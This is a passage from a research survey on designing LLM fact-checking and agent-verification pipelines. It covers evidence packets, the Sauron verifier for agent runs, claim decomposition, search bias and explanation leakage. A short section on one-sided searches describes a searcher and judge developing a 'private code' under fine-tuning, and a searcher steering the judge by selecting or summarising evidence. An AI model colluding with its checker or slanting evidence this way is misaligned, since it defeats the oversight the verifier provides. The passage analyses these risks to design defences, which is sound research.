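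More searching did not recover the loss. The agent used about 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of one, and its accuracy ranged from 5 points below that of the single search to 6 points above, with all differences within the margin of error. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 points less accurate, also within the margin of error.

The rules also caused errors. With the small collections, 33 claims ended as "not enough information" even though the correct verdict was supported or refuted and the packet held all the evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of them, and a rule replaced its verdict on the other 18. One of those 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the passage as refuting the claim, but its verdict was "supported". Because of this mismatch, the program changed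 the verdict to "not enough information".

That example shows why the figure of 18 overstates the harm. In eight of those cases the judge's verdict was already wrong, so the rules removed only ten correct verdicts. The check on who said what removed seven of the ten. It also ran by mistake on a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states, because the program parsed "states" as a verb. The rules corrected five wrong verdicts, but on AVeriTeC they reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than always answering "refuted" would have got.

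A fixed packet also makes judges easy to compare. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical packets to ten models, and each abstained on between 8% and 38% of the claims whose correct verdict was supported or refuted. In 27 cases, across eight of the models, the verdict contradicted every passage the judge had marked with confidence. The marks implied the correct verdict in 19 of these cases, so computing the verdict from the marks in code would have fixed most of them.

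The study is limited because the team used all 293 claims while developing the system and the main judge is a small model. When the team repeated the single search on the small collections, the judge received identical input for every claim, yet 20 verdicts changed. Differences of a few points between search methods are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Checking each statement against its source

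Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, separate the work at a different point. Their system, Sauron, checks whether an AI agent completed a task properly. In place of a claim it has a criterion, such as "The stored house-fund goal is $20,000", and its evidence is the log of the agent's actions and the files and data it left behind. It works in five steps:

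1. An investigator, itself a language-model agent, searches the log and files with queries that return a limited amount of text.
2. The investigator writes a statement and gives the exact location of its source.
3. A program fetches the source. For an exact statement, such as the value of the stored goal, code compares the two. For anything that needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the statement and the source text, and decides whether the text fully supports it.
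4. Rejected statements go back to the investigator with a reason, and it can revise them.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict on the criterion. A final check accepts it only if verified statements support it, and the system issues a receipt listing those statements and their sources.

One criterion requires the Amazon spending in a saved report to match the account data. The investigator finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data. Once the system verifies both findings, it can accept the verdict that the agent failed the criterion.

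The exclusion guarantee applies to each interpretive check, because the checker can't see the rest of the log or the investigator's reasoning, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the verdict. The investigator has read everything it retrieved and decides which statements to submit, so a receipt shows that the verdict has support but not that the investigator reached it from that support. The investigator can also revise rejected statements, so it may eventually find a wording that the checker wrongly accepts. A builder who wants a full bottleneck could send only the criterion and the cited source text to a new judge.

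Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria with human verdicts, taken from 100 agent runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron detected unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.96 and cost 23% less than Gandalf, the strongest of the other verifiers, which scored 0.92 without access to the log. In a test on 860 criteria, access to the evidence in the log mattered more than the checks on Sauron's statements. Removing the log lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the checks lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

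On runs with planted faults, Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Even with the full log, Gandalf detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%, so access to the log doesn't fully explain the difference.

Sauron's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. All but three of these differences were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed, so verifying statements can't settle them. Sauron also marks a criterion as unmet by default when the investigator runs out of budget. A fact-checker should instead return "not enough information" for the claim.

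### Matching evidence to each part of a claim

When a claim has several parts, the builder can also choose whether to give the judge all the evidence together or separate passages for each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, compared these options on 399 Twitter rumours, which they split into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators gave each sub-claim a verdict and marked the shortest evidence that justified it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then judged the full claims, except those that annotators had labelled unverified.

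| Evidence in the prompt | Sub-claim verdicts in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, claim not split | None | 56.4 |
| All of it, repeated for each sub-claim | None | 58.1 |
| All of it, repeated for each sub-claim | Human | 58.7 |
| Matched to each sub-claim | None | 54.9 |
| Matched to each sub-claim | Human | 62.7 |
| All of it, repeated for each sub-claim | Predicted by Qwen | 43.4 |
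| Matched to each sub-claim | Predicted by Qwen | 59.6 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps only when each sub-claim has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. That combination gave the best score, but its prompt included human verdicts on every sub-claim, which a verifier wouldn't have in practice. Evidence matched to each sub-claim, without verdicts, gave the lowest F1 of the first five rows.

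The last two rows are closer to real use, but they come from a smaller test set and are best compared with each other. When the sub-claim verdicts contained errors, matching the evidence added 16 points. The gain may be smaller in practice, because people chose the matched evidence to justify a verdict they had already reached, and an automatic searcher would match it less well.

Repeating all the evidence for every sub-claim lowered F1 from 75.5 to 68.8 on MMM-Fact, a dataset with several sources per claim. On COVID-Fact, which has one source per claim, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

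Akhter and colleagues also argue, on thin evidence, that leaving a doubtful sub-claim unverified does less damage than giving it a wrong verdict. With matched evidence, predictions from a graph network that left 35% of sub-claims unverified led to a final F1 of 58.4, slightly below the 59.6 from Qwen's predictions, which left 16% unverified.

In all of these tests, a single model call received every sub-claim together with its evidence. A stricter design would give each judge only one sub-claim and its passages, then combine the verdicts in code. The study leaves fixed rules for combining verdicts to future work.

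### One-sided searches

When the searcher and the judge are both prompted models, no gradient runs from the verdict back to the searcher, so the two can't gradually learn a private code. Fine-tuning the searcher on whether the judge's verdicts were right would restore the incentive to develop one.

A searcher that has formed a view can still act as a dominant selector and pass on only the passages that fit it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in how a model selects evidence from bias in how it interprets it. A fresh judge may avoid the searcher's bias in interpretation, but it can't correct for passages the searcher leaves out.

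Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much a wrong starting hypothesis affects a search. They generated small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each agent could make up to eight searches or document reads before answering a question. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table shows how much that suggestion lowered performance, in percentage points.

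| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fewer runs that retrieved contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

A separate judge would help some of these systems more than others. With the two GPT-5.6 models, the contrary documents often never appeared in the search results, so no judge could have used them. With GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5, those documents appeared as often as before, but the agent still answered wrongly more often. A judge that hadn't seen the user's suggestion might have done better if the agent had passed those documents on, but Xiao and Yu did not test this.

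Another of their experiments supports using a fixed packet of evidence. When a document supporting the wrong answer came first in the search results, nine of the ten models gave that answer clearly more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the prompt contained all the evidence and the models didn't have to search, order had a clear effect on only one of the ten. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

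A searcher that uses the claim as its query may find mostly text that agrees with it. A simple precaution is to run a second search for evidence against the claim and give the judge the best passages from both searches.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) builds a similar precaution into its "Tribunal". Advocates quote passages that support or refute the claim. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without being told who proposed it or for which side. The verdict is "refuted" if an accepted quotation contradicts the claim and none supports it, and "supported" in the reverse case. The auditor can also read the unquoted passages, so the design guarantees only that text outside the original packet is excluded. Only 2 of the 958 verdicts the system issued were "conflicting evidence".

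### What the judge already knows

Restricting the judge's input doesn't remove what the model learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 76.7 out of 100 on AVeriTeC with no evidence, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini scored 72.0 with retrieved documents. A prompt can tell the judge to ignore outside knowledge, but a builder has to test whether it does. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, remove the sentences that a verifier cites, ask for a new verdict, and repeat. A verifier that relied on the evidence should soon answer "not enough information", but Llama-3.1-8B kept giving definite verdicts on many FEVER claims. In one example, after the supporting sentence for a claim about the band Queen was removed,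 a Llama model kept its verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence. Some of this persistence may come from relevant sentences left in the document or from the claim's wording. Deng and colleagues reduced it by training verifiers on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without, where the right answer to the second is "not enough information". This training makes the verdict depend more on the evidence but doesn't remove the knowledge from the model's weights.

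### Quotations and summaries

When the searcher quotes the source, a program can check that the quotation appears there. If the searcher writes a summary instead, it can put the verdict in the summary. A judge that reads "the records confirm that the claim is true" will probably answer "supported", and the searcher will have made the decision.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, studied bottlenecks made of written explanations. One model wrote an explanation from the question, and a second chose among the possible answers using only the explanation. One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the possible answers "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The second model received these answers and the human explanation, that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time,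 but not the question.

On the harder version of this commonsense dataset, the second model was right 68.6% of the time with human explanations but only 45.5% of the time with the first model's explanations. A model that saw both the question and the human explanation was right 80.8% of the time. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that such pipelines don't suit reasoning tasks, because the explanation alone isn't enough.

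Part of this objection doesn't apply to claim verification, since the judge normally sees the claim. But another part still applies, because Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a model has to predict an answer implicitly before it can explain one. The same is true of a searcher that writes a summary, and it can fit the text to its answer much more freely than a searcher that can only quote.

They also found that explanations helped the second model more when the first model produced an answer as well. Accuracy rose from 45.5% to 53.2%, which they treat as a sign of better explanations, but an explanation can also raise accuracy by giving away the answer.

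Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, developed a score that tries to separate the two:

1. Train a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. A small model is unlikely to follow the reasoning, so these words probably give the answer away.
2. Have another model rewrite those words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is Yes" also becomes "The answer is No", while most of the factual content stays the same.
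3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever changes between them.
4. Measure how much the original explanation helps that evaluator.

The score is

RORA = average of [log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)]

where *x* is the question, *r* the explanation and *y* the correct answer. The evaluator *p* sees the explanation, and the baseline model *p₀* doesn't.

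Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The table compares it with the older method of measuring how much an explanation raises accuracy, which Wiegreffe and colleagues also used. The two columns have different scales.

| Explanation | RORA | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.138 |
| The same facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.406 |
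| The question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.043 | 0.376 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.038 | 0.406 |

The older measure scores "The answer is True" much higher as an explanation than the facts. RORA scores the facts higher, and their score barely changes when the answer is added to them. RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges.

RORA doesn't test whether an explanation is true. An invented fact that points to the correct answer could score well, and so could a summary that leaves out the opposing evidence. A builder who needs summaries, perhaps because the sources are too long to quote, can have an isolated checker compare each sentence with its source, as Sauron does. The builder can also show the source passage next to the summary. Omissions are harder to catch, because every sentence in a one-sided summary can be accurate.
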